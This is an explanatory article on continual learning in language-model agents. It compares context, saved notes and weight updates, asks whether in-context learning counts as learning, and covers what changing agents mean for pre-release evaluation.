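# Whether deployed language-model agents should learn continuously, and how that changes evaluation

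## How language-model agents are built, tested and changed after release

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces text, a program around it carries out the actions specified in that text (such as searching the web, editing a file or running tests), and the program returns the results to the model, which produces the next step. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside the code editor Cursor all work this way. Developers normally train the model before release, and ordinary use doesn't change it afterwards. In continual learning, by contrast, an agent keeps changing in lasting ways while people use it. Researchers disagree about whether released agents should do this, and about how much people can learn from testing an agent that later changes. Both disagreements depend on where in the agent a change is stored and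 how long it lasts.

### The parts of an agent

A model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and training adjusts them to improve the continuations. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers test checkpoints, go back to them when something goes wrong, and build on them. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company's coding model Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, both started from the same open-source checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

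A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This text, called its context window, holds the developer's instructions, the user's requests, the results of tool calls and whatever the model has written so far. Only the weights and the text in the window affect what the model produces next. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls one exchange within a window a turn and counts interactions in separate windows as separate sessions.

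The scaffold, which many developers call the harness, is the program that fills the model's context window, calls the model and carries out its actions. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently if their scaffolds put different text into the window or offer different tools, so testing the model alone is not enough to test the agent.

Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Asawa (2026) describes the usual procedure in the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*. The tester gives the model one task at a time, discards the experience after each, and combines the independent scores at the end.

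### The usual order of work

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then continue with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights towards answers that people prefer. This training happens in large stages before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, and telling the model during a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. After training, the developer freezes the weights and tests the model on benchmarks and by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then releases the model, and later trains and tests a better version and replaces the old one with it.

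Pacchiardi and colleagues define "frozen" precisely. Let *z* be everything inside the system that its past could have altered, such as earlier inputs and outputs, memories and weights, and let *x* be the current input. The system draws its output at random from a probability distribution, p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* keeps the value it had at release, so the distribution depends only on *x*, and the same question gets the same spread of answers no matter when it is asked or who asks it. In a system that learns, *z* changes, so the spread of answers to the same question may change from one day to the next.

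Freezing a system is stricter than freezing a model, because a model's weights can stay fixed for a year while the text in its context window changes every minute and a folder of notes stored beside it grows every day. People who say that today's agents "don't learn after release" usually mean only that the weights stay fixed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the sharpest departure from the usual order with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot. After its developer trains, evaluates and deploys it, CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. By month six, its weights differ from those it had in month one and from those anyone evaluated.

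### One remark, four agents

Suppose that on Monday a programmer tells a coding agent that her firm's billing system stores amounts in cents, so an entry of 1999 means $19.99. On Tuesday she asks for a script that emails customers what they owe, without repeating the remark. The agent could be any of four versions. Version A starts every task afresh. Version B has been working in one long session since Monday morning. Version C wrote itself a note about the billing format. Version D had its weights updated overnight, when the developer trained it on Monday's conversation.

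| Version | Where the fact is on Tuesday | How long it lasts | Can a person read and delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fresh start | Nowhere; the agent has to work out the unit from the code, or guess | It went when Monday's task ended | Nothing remains to read |
| B: one long session | In the context window | Until the session ends or the line drops out of the window | Yes |
| C: saved note | In a file that the scaffold loads into the window | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Yes, if the note is in plain text |
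| D: updated weights | Spread through the weights, if the update took hold | Until a later update disturbs it or the developer restores an older checkpoint | Not directly; restoring an older checkpoint also removes everything else learned since |

Version A may well get the script right, since a column called "amount_cents" would be enough for that. But it may also email a customer a bill for $1,999, and Monday's remark does not change how likely that is.

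The other versions match the three levels of continual learning that Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish: in-context, storage-based and parameter-based. "Weight-based" is a plainer name for the main form of parameter-based learning.

In-context learning, which version B uses, is the most fragile route. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that it changes nothing persistently and is limited by the size of the context window. Some researchers doubt that it counts as learning at all. When a long session fills the window, the scaffold has to drop or condense older text, and a passing remark about cents can be lost. *Panini* (2026), a paper on structured memory for language models, points out that standard in-context learning also has no rule for what to select, store or accumulate.

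Storage-based learning supplies such a rule, or at least a place to keep information. Version C's note takes effect only when the scaffold copies it from the disk into the context window at the start of the next session. There it is text like any other, so the agent may not follow it reliably. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the agent's saved notes as context, not as enforced settings, and if two of the user's written rules contradict each other, the agent may pick one arbitrarily.

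Notes can outlast the model that wrote them. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a window of one million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, about four characters of English). Each task takes up 500,000 tokens, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If every task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the agent does ten tasks a day, the space lasts 50 days. By then the developer has released a new version, which inherits the notes and condenses them, gaining perhaps another 50 days. This calculation applies only if the agent loads all its notes every time. Claude Code automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, roughly 6,000 tokens, and an agent adding 1,000 tokens per task would reach that limit after about six tasks. In practice, then, the agent depends heavily on condensing its notes well and finding the older ones again.

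An agent's notes are much easier to check and correct than its weights. Someone can verify, update or remove each record in a store of notes separately, whereas weights offer no built-in way to trace a piece of knowledge to its source or to retract it alone. *Panini* makes this comparison and cites earlier work in which direct edits to the facts in a model's weights began to degrade after as few as ten updates. If the firm switches its billing system to whole dollars in March, someone can correct version C by deleting one line from its notes. Version D needs more training, and nobody can open a file afterwards to confirm that the old fact is gone.

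The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds two distinctions. Updates may be bounded or unbounded, and unbounded updates let the agent drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer evaluated. Memories may belong to one running copy of the agent or be shared by many. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and so is legibility. A note can be stored as neural activations, which nobody can read at a glance, and researchers may yet find ways to interpret some changes to weights.

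### Scaffold, tools and the question of what counts

An agent can also change through updates to its tools or scaffold. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the six-part 2026 sequence that includes the post on safety, lists five places where a lasting update can be made: the weights, the context window, memory banks, the scaffold and the tools. In the billing case, the agent might write a small program that converts cents to dollars and keep it as a tool, or it might alter its scaffold so that the billing tests run before every change to that part of the code. Either change lasts until someone removes the code. A person can read the code, but working out how a rewritten scaffold affects the agent's behaviour takes more effort than reading a one-line note.

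Authors file these changes differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues put changes to an agent's architecture under the parameter-based level, together with changes to weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional tasks, draws the line at the edge of the model instead. It describes a learner by its weights θ and by the state *s* that it keeps outside them, and writes one step of learning as

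(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where *e* is the experience available at that step and *U* is whatever procedure turns experience into change. Version C alters *s* and leaves θ alone. Version D alters θ. Version B alters neither, because its window is not a lasting store. For anyone deciding what to inspect, this division is the handier one, since a tool or a scaffold is a file that a person can open and θ is not.

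The LessWrong sequence defines a continual learner as an agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", which is more or less a yes-or-no matter. By that definition, version A is not a continual learner, while versions C and D are. Version B is a borderline case because the sequence counts effective in-context learning over very long contexts as continual learning, but as a weaker form than weight updates that persist indefinitely. How effective a continual learner is depends on whether it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates, and avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could do before. An agent that only tries twenty solutions and submits the best does not meet the definition, since it has improved one answer without a persistent update. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that such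 methods usually leave the system itself unchanged.

Others define the term more narrowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves it for changes to weights, and treats a chatbot that recalls a user's name as only looking it up. Pacchiardi and colleagues count notes but exclude new releases and one-off retraining by a user, because in neither case does the system adapt continuously and on its own. The wide definition is better for thinking about evaluation. Version C will write a different script on Tuesday from the one its checkpoint would have written in a test the week before, whether or not the cause is called learning.

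### Why developers freeze weights in the first place

The oldest reason for caution about version D is forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* describes 1989 research showing that when neural networks learned one task after another, later updates could overwrite what they had learned earlier, an effect researchers named catastrophic interference. This happens because the tasks share weights, so an adjustment that helps with the new task also changes weights the old task relied on. Later work tried to protect old knowledge by mixing stored examples back into training, penalising changes to the weights that mattered most, or giving each task its own part of the network. Hou and colleagues note that nearly all of these methods assumed that learning happens before deployment and that ability resides in the weights. Few-shot prompting weakened the second assumption in 2020, when researchers showed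 that a large language model could take up a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations in its context. Its weights stay fixed, so nothing in them is overwritten. In 2023, agents began to keep lessons and reusable skills from one task to the next, and version C builds on that work.

### What ordinary products do

In-context learning is very common in language-model agents by late 2026. Any agent that reads the result of its last action before choosing the next one relies on it.

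Storage is common, but the defaults differ. Anthropic states that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, which by itself would make the product version A. However, two kinds of file carry knowledge across sessions. The user writes CLAUDE.md files, and the agent writes its own notes through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default and keeps a separate folder for each project. The agent saves only what it judges likely to be useful later, so some sessions add nothing. Whether the programmer gets version A or version C on Tuesday can therefore depend on whether the agent saved a remark about cents. She can avoid this uncertainty by adding the line to CLAUDE.md herself.

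Codex's memories, by contrast, are off until the user enables them, and at launch they were not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once they are enabled, Codex turns earlier conversations into files on the user's own machine. It does this in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while, so a fact mentioned in the afternoon may not be saved by evening. Users can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand-editing as the main way to control memories, and tells teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate instruction file. Besides memories, OpenAI's *Customization* lists skills (saved workflows that the agent can reuse), connections to outside tools, and subagents to which the main agent can delegate work.

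Weight updates from live use are much rarer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in detail. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current Composer checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into reward signals and uses these to adjust all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint against its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Whether this is continual learning depends on the definition. Pacchiardi and colleagues would exclude it because each checkpoint is a new release that the developer has tested, but it fits the LessWrong sequence's description because the changes come from live use and can arrive several times a day.

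Cursor's loop is also very different from version D in the billing example. The signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say that progress requires large batches. One programmer's remark about cents would affect the weights only slightly, if at all, because the reward is pooled over a great many users, some of whose firms store amounts in dollars. The company says it is still exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

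## Whether solving a new problem in conversation counts as learning

One programmer's remark may leave no trace in a model's weights, yet an agent that has just read it can write the correct billing script a minute later. This suggests a simple argument that agents already learn all day long, whatever happens to their weights:

1. Some problems that agents meet in use have no solution stored from training.
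2. Agents solve some of these problems.
3. To solve such a problem, an agent has to gain a competence that it lacked.
4. Gaining a competence through experience is learning.

The conclusion is that agents learn as they go, even if a developer freezes their weights. The name "in-context learning" doesn't help us judge this argument. *Nested Learning* (2025), for example, defines it as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, which already uses the disputed word. The premises need to be checked separately, and the last two are much weaker than the first two.

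### Problems with no stored answer

Models train on so much text that a problem that seems new to the user may have a near-copy in the training data, such as an old riddle with the names changed. A right answer may then be recall. Worked examples in the prompt can make recall more likely. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that, in most of its comparisons, prompts with examples brought up significantly more memorised training data than prompts without. Where the examples helped, performance correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised data. This doesn't prove that recall produced the right answers, but it is a good reason to distrust demonstrations of learning that use published data.

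But Premise 1 requires only that some problems lack a stored solution, and such problems are easy to find. No training text records how one particular firm's billing system stores amounts. Researchers can also construct such problems. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes an experiment with transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. The models were trained from scratch on linear functions, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add up the results. When given input-output pairs from a function it had not been trained on, a trained model predicted further outputs about as well as least squares, the best standard method for this task. A stored list of functions can't explain this, because there are infinitely many linear functions.

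Unsolved problems make the clearest case. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) includes work on a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955. If the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* are split into two sets of equal size, and we count how often each difference occurs between a member of one set and a member of the other, how low can the count of the most common difference be? The best human upper bound was 0.380927*n* for large *n*, and the AI system AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924*n*. As a baseline for their own method, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a frozen open model, gpt-oss-120b, make 25,600 independent attempts, the best of which gave 0.380906*n*. If nobody had found a construction that good, the training data can't have contained it, so premises 1 and 2 both hold.

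### Whether a new solution needs a new ability

The same result is a problem for premise 3, because the model produced something new to mathematics without any lasting change in what it could do. Its weights were the same on the last attempt as on the first, and nothing passed from one attempt to another, so a repeat of the whole exercise the next morning would have had the same chance of success.

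Arithmetic works the same way. If a user makes up two twelve-digit numbers, almost certainly no document contains their product. An agent with a reliable method of multiplication still gets the product right, and it is no better at multiplication afterwards.

A defender of premise 3 could reply that the learning happens within a single attempt. In most of the domains that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried, the prompt and the model's reasoning could run to 26,000 tokens, which is enough to try an idea, find its flaw and try another. That process may well be learning, but a right answer at the end is not evidence of it, because the model could have reached the same answer with a method it already had.

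"Competence" has two meanings here. If it means being able to give this particular answer, premise 3 is true, but multiplying two numbers counts as learning. Premise 4 is plausible only if competence means an ability that carries over to further problems of the same kind. Premise 3 is then false as a general claim, because only some solutions involve a gain in that ability, and someone has to check which ones do.

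It is hard to check whether a model has learned from examples in a prompt, because its performance can improve even when it has learned nothing from them. Suppose a prompt pairs the French "chat" with "cat" and "chien" with "dog", then gives "cheval", and the model outputs "horse". The model could already translate "cheval", and the examples only indicated that the user wanted a translation.

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. Under some further mild conditions, they proved that a model with fixed weights can efficiently pick up one of these tasks from examples in its context. In their setting, the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it.

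Experiments on real models give mixed evidence, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning without training*. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with random ones, and performance did not fall dramatically. This is what one would expect if the examples only indicate which task the user wants. Wei and colleagues later found that the result depends on model size, and that larger models do start to learn from switched labels. Since these models follow labels that contradict their training, they are not just retrieving what they had already learned.

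An agent can gain as little from a conversation as the meaning of one invented word. Suppose a user tells an agent that "drell" means to delete every second paragraph of a document, then asks it to drell a ten-paragraph memo. The agent deletes five paragraphs. It could already count and delete, so it gained only the link between the word and the operation. But it could not have had that link before, and it can now drell any other document too.

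*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) tested a simpler version with five prompts, each of which stated that someone lives in "Kjheergg", an invented place, and asked where that person lives. The original model answered all five correctly. A copy with additional training got three right and named a different city for the other two, presumably because its training had paired those people's names with other places. What a model learned in training can therefore override what it reads in its window. Repeating a word from the previous sentence is very weak evidence of a new ability, whereas drelling an unfamiliar memo requires the agent to apply the definition.

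Even so, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn against reading much into new labels in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* They found that models could pick up unfamiliar labels from context only when the data otherwise resembled the training data. On tasks unlike any in training, the models behaved as if they were fitting a kind of function learned in training to the new examples. Models trained on several tasks tended to apply whichever learned function gave the lowest error.

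Selecting from possibilities that already existed can still count as learning. In statistics, learning usually is selection. A least-squares fit, for example, counts as learning even though it picks one function from a family of linear functions that was fixed beforehand. Whether a model learns from the examples in a conversation depends on whether training had already supplied the particular task or function they pick out. If the model has practised ten tasks, the examples only have to indicate which one to use, but a model that finds one unfamiliar function among infinitely many has taken something from the examples that it did not have before.

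A single score for in-context learning can mix up learning a new task with recovering one seen in training. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) therefore treats them as abilities to assess separately. Improving one can also weaken the other. According to the theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), giving rare cases more weight in the training data makes a model better at selecting the right task, but worse at generalising when training data is limited.

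### A formal definition put to the test

The most direct attempt to settle the matter is by de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. De Wynter starts from probably approximately correct learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A task is an unknown rule that labels each input 0 or 1. The learner *f* sees labelled examples drawn from some distribution P, and its error on a set of examples is the share that it labels wrongly. It has learned the task if, for a fresh set of examples *E*,

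Pr[error(*f*, *E*) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are tolerances below one half. In words, the learner will very probably make few mistakes. De Wynter requires this even when *E* comes from a distribution Q that differs from P.

The definition places no condition on how the learner works, so its weights need not change and its success need not last beyond the test. A frozen model with ninety-nine labelled examples in its context window and a hundredth input to label can serve as *f*, so in-context learning can count as learning in the mathematical sense. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model meets the inequality.

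De Wynter ran four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine artificial tasks, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, and another was to decide whether a string contains "abcabb". Others involved reversed strings, mazes, paths through graphs and a vending machine. The inputs used as little natural language as possible, and some consisted of arbitrary symbols, so that the models had to rely on the examples instead of familiar words. De Wynter also gave 5% of the items the wrong label. A model that had learned a task would score at most 95%, so a higher score would suggest memorisation.

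The experiments varied nearly everything else about the prompt. Prompts contained from 0 to 100 examples. Some described the task, others gave only examples, and one set replaced the description with random words. Some asked the model to work through steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). De Wynter also shuffled the examples, changed the balance of their labels, and made the test inputs less like the example inputs in four stages.

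Average accuracy rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful usually associated with in-context learning. As the number grew, the differences between models shrank, and prompts with random words in place of the instructions did almost as well as prompts with sensible instructions. By then, accuracy depended mostly on the examples. Average accuracy on finding "abcabb" reached as high as 94%.

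Accuracy reached only 63% on checking a route through a maze, although in theory an equally simple machine can do both tasks. Accuracy on recognising reversed strings peaked at 61%. When the models had to calculate the vending machine's final balance instead of checking one, they got 16% right, and additional examples made almost no difference. Here the models solved some problems without learning anything about the task, a possibility that premise 3 overlooks.

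Some of the improvement elsewhere may not come from learning the task either. In one maze task, average accuracy without a description rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. The task has balanced yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. At 9%, most answers must have been in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors. Much of the increase could therefore come from models learning how to format an answer, and only the part above 50% clearly has to do with mazes.

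Accuracy also fell as the test inputs became less similar to the examples. The decline was steepest with chain-of-thought prompts, which otherwise worked best on four of the nine tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because the models rely too heavily on statistical regularities in the prompt.

Whether the models learned depends partly on how strictly learning is defined. Valiant's standard framework draws training and test examples from the same distribution. De Wynter presents the switch to a different test distribution as a matter of notation, but it makes the definition more demanding. De Wynter's conventional comparison methods, such as decision trees, also got worse on shifted inputs in all but one of the tasks where they were tested, yet few people would say that a decision tree fails to learn. These methods beat the models'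 average performance in half the tasks, but they trained on 2,000 examples, while the models saw at most 100. It would be fairer to say that the models learned some tasks narrowly. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better in this setup but to remain inconsistent across tasks.

### Being told the rules

De Wynter's artificial alphabets are a rough stand-in for another hard case, a constructed language. Suppose a linguist invents a language, gives an agent a short textbook on it and asks for translations of sentences that aren't in the textbook. Good translations would be strong evidence of a new competence, since the agent can't have seen the language before, though it may still draw on similar languages that it knows. De Wynter's tasks require much less, only a judgment about whether a string follows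 a rule. When the prompt included the full grammar, average accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary description.

Games raise the same difficulty. People would normally say that an agent has learned how an unfamiliar game works if it can make legal moves after reading the rules, but it may still play badly. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different sizes on six games, including checkers, poker and Stratego, with and without a description of each game's rules and strategies. Every model played against the same 32-billion-parameter opponent. The description lowered the win rate of the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in every game, and raised the win rates of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models in most games.

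Each comparison rests on 20 matches per condition, so one win changes the win rate by five percentage points. All six games are also well known, so the description may have reminded the larger models of strategies from training. Testing a game that was absent from training would remove that doubt. The experiment does show that a model can't always use the information it is given, since the smallest model played worse with the rules in its context window than without them.

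### Context as a temporary change of weights

Another argument for calling this learning is mathematical. Dherin and colleagues proved that a context affects a transformer's output exactly as a certain change to its weights would. If changing weights is learning, the argument goes, then reading a prompt is learning too.

A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer first combines information from the context with the token that the model is currently processing, and a conventional neural network then processes the result. Call the token *x*, the context *C* and the first weight matrix of that network *W*. Write A(*C*, *x*) for the output of the attention layer with the context and A(*x*) for its output without. The derivation has three steps:

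1. With the context present, the network receives *W*A(*C*, *x*). Without it, the network receives *W*A(*x*).
2. Look for a change Δ*W* that makes up the difference, so that (*W* + Δ*W*)A(*x*) = *W*A(*C*, *x*). Everything after this point in the block is then identical.
3. Many matrices would do. The smallest is Δ*W* = *W*[A(*C*, *x*) − A(*x*)]A(*x*)ᵀ / ‖A(*x*)‖².

For example, suppose the vectors and matrices are single numbers. The weight is 3, and the attention layer outputs 2 without the context and 4 with it. With the context, the network receives 3 × 4 = 12. Without the context, it would receive the same value if the weight were 6, because 6 × 2 = 12. The context therefore has the same effect as adding 3 to the weight.

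The proof needs few assumptions. A(*x*) must not be zero, and the context must reach the rest of the block only through the attention layer's output. Real transformers also have connections that skip parts of a block. To account for these, Dherin and colleagues add a second correction, a vector, and apply both corrections in every block. In a ten-layer transformer they trained on linear regression, the outputs with the real context and with the altered weights differed by about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends an earlier form of the result to other positions in the text and to later blocks, again with experiments on simple regression.

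However, no weights actually change, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit". The update also depends on the token the model is processing. Suppose that for another token the attention layer outputs 5 without the context and 6 with it. The equivalent weight is then 3 × 6 / 5 = 3.6, not 6. In general, no single lasting weight change exactly reproduces the context's effect on every token. In a one-layer model, Dherin and colleagues did find a single change that came close, and it worked better on new inputs when they calculated it from more inputs.

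The equation shows that context can have the same effect as a weight change, but this is limited support for calling the effect learning, because some weight changes teach a network nothing. The equation holds for any prompt, including gibberish, and even for an untrained network with random weights, which can't do anything useful.

Dherin and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence of learning. They fed a trained transformer examples of a linear function one at a time and calculated the implicit weight update after each. Separately, they trained the weights on the same examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Both procedures reduced the error on new inputs similarly, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. When they replaced attention with an older recurrent design, the same equation applied, but the updates did not stabilize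 as examples accumulated. So whether anything like learning happens depends on the trained model and the task. The task here was linear regression, which is far simpler than a conversation with an agent.

### When nothing persists

Premise 4 faces a different objection. Version B of the billing agent loses whatever it picks up when its long session ends, which is a reason to doubt that it learned anything.

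In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties for agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. The first is that the agent has one uninterrupted lifetime, with no resets that restore a predefined state or erase the consequences of its actions. It keeps updating throughout, and nobody tells it where one task ends and another begins. The second is that the agent keeps its useful abilities while remaining able to learn new ones. The sixth is that it retains information for its whole lifetime and retrieves it when relevant. An agent that begins every session with an empty context window falls short of this standard, however well it does within a session, because each new session returns it to its state at release.

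But the ten properties are a standard for a whole agent over its whole lifetime. Meinert and colleagues call them desirable, not necessary, and know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten. An agent can learn something in a single afternoon even if it fails as a lifelong learner. A hotel guest who uses her room number for three days and then forgets it had still learned it, because she could not otherwise have forgotten it.

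A better comparison for version B might be a driver who follows a map. She makes every turn correctly but couldn't repeat the journey without the map, so most people would say she hasn't learned the route. A model consults its context window in much the same way each time it produces a token. But if the driver used the map to work out that the city's even-numbered streets all run east, and then used that pattern to find an address the map doesn't show, she did learn something, even if she forgot it by evening. The useful distinction is between looking up an answer in the material and inferring something from it that works in other cases.

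Yuksekgonul and colleagues also use commuting to question the boundary between practice and performance. This morning's journey to work is both a test, because the commuter needs to arrive, and training, because the experience will help on later mornings. Machine learning has traditionally separated the two, using different data for each, but in human life a single act is often both. By the same reasoning, an agent can be learning while it does a job, but it doesn't follow that every job teaches it something. The journey counts as training only if the commuter retains some of the experience on a later morning.

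The method in the same paper differs from the paper's own example on this point. It takes one hard problem and updates the model's weights after each of 50 rounds of 512 attempts, so the model improves at that problem while working on it. The improvement is real, but the aim is a single excellent solution, and nobody relies on the changed model afterwards. Where a change is stored therefore does not determine whether it lasts, since version C of the billing agent never changes a weight and can still use its note about cents for years.

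### Solving, adapting and retaining

Much of the disagreement goes away once "learning" is split into three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | It produced a correct answer | Score the answer |
| The agent adapted | Earlier experience made it better at further problems of the same kind | Give it a new problem, once with the earlier experience and once without |
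| The agent retained the gain | The improvement survived the end of the session and other work in between | Start a new session, have it do something else, then test it again |

An agent that multiplies two large numbers has solved a problem using a skill it already had. An agent that is taught a made-up verb, "drell", and then drells a new memo has adapted, because it could not have done this without the definition. If it can still drell the following week, whether from a saved note or from updated weights, it has also retained the word. If it loses the skill when the context window is cleared, it still adapted, but it did not retain what it was taught.

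The four premises support a weaker conclusion than the one the argument draws. Agents clearly solve problems for which they have no stored answer, and the experiments with linear functions and artificial strings show that they sometimes adapt. But the argument doesn't establish how far they can adapt using context alone, or that they retain anything.

Retention is also the easiest of the three to get wrong in a test. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which a learner's performance on an old task drops sharply when it moves to a new one and later recovers, so a test during the drop would record a loss that isn't permanent. It is just as easy to mistake fresh problem-solving for memory, because Version A of the billing agent can get the script right from a column name alone. To rule that out, the test has to use something the agent can't work out afresh, such as the meaning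 of "drell".

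## Whether learning in the context window can replace changing the weights

If an agent can learn the word "drell" from one sentence, it might learn a whole profession from a long enough text, and developers would then have little reason to change its weights after release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has speculated that longer context windows could allow continual learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that they aren't enough on their own, because an agent can get new information from text in the window but can't learn new concepts without changes to its weights.

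### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes is concerned with learning that builds on itself for years and leads to ideas that nobody showed the learner, which is more demanding than learning a made-up verb and remembering it next week. His examples are AlphaZero, which went from random weights to expert play at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends twenty years becoming a leading expert. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she could become.

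Byrnes begins with an example of imitation. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict every move of a program that is teaching itself the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects that it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than anything it saw in training. The original program improved because an algorithm kept changing its weights, whereas the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing text. Byrnes accepts that transformers may imitate a small number of weight updates this way, but he doubts that they can imitate millions.

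In the discussion that followed, he gave a second argument, which applies to a frozen language model however its developer trained it:

1. Some subjects consist of interlocking concepts, which a learner has to understand in a certain order.
2. A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, and the fixed number of layers limits how many steps of understanding can follow one another.
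3. Whatever the model writes goes into the context window, where the next forward pass has to read it afresh with the same weights.
4. If understanding a subject takes more steps than one pass allows, no text can make the model understand it well enough to write a useful next token.

Notes therefore can't replace changed weights in such a subject, no matter how many the model writes or how long its context window is.

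Premises 2 and 3 are largely facts about transformers. When a model processes token 72, layer 4 can use what the first three layers computed for token 12, but not what layer 7 computed for it. Information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through the text the model generates. The dispute is mostly about premise 4 and how many subjects fit premise 1.

### A model that has never seen a matrix

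Byrnes's main illustration is a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that builds on it, then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer them and develop the subject further.

Byrnes strongly predicts that a model with no knowledge of linear algebra couldn't learn it from textbooks in its context window. Linear algebra has dozens of concepts that textbooks explain in terms of one another, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors. A reader who knows none of these terms learns almost nothing from a typical sentence, such as one explaining that performing a row operation on a matrix gives the same result as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. The model would have to make sense of such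 sentences within one forward pass to write the first token of its answer, then start again for the second.

A student with the same books would also be lost on the first day. But she changes as she reads, so after a few weeks she begins to understand what the sentence describes, and her own notes make sense to her. Byrnes adds that if she could send those notes back to herself on the first day, they would help very little. A textbook is roughly a set of notes from someone who understands the subject, and owning one doesn't teach anyone the subject. He expects the model to fail in the same way if its context window also contains the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent matrices in the nineteenth century.

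He also offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make sense if models can fluently use only the concepts they met in training. Models also do worse on unusual private codebases, which have many interdependent parts and aren't on the internet. Both observations are also consistent with other views. Training data is valuable even if models can learn concepts from context, and an agent may fail in a private codebase because it never found the relevant file.

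### The replies

The most direct reply is that writing removes the limit in premise 2. Each token a model produces from its last layer becomes input to its first layer, so a 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 60,000 layers in sequence. For example, the model might work out in its late layers that a matrix is a way of transforming lists of numbers, and write that down. Its early layers can then use that sentence in later passes.

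Each handover carries little information, however. The model reduces the thousands of numbers in its last layer to one token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. Byrnes also argues that the textbook probably contains the helpful sentence already, and that the model's own notes only make the textbook longer. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that was never trained on linear algebra.

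A model could perhaps work through a textbook by replacing each new term with terms it already knows and writing down the result. For example, the rule that turns a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times the original pair. A mathematician would call (1, 1) an eigenvector of this rule, but anyone who can add and multiply can follow the example without the word. If a model can work through a whole textbook this way, premise 4 is too strong, because no single pass has to contain the whole subject.

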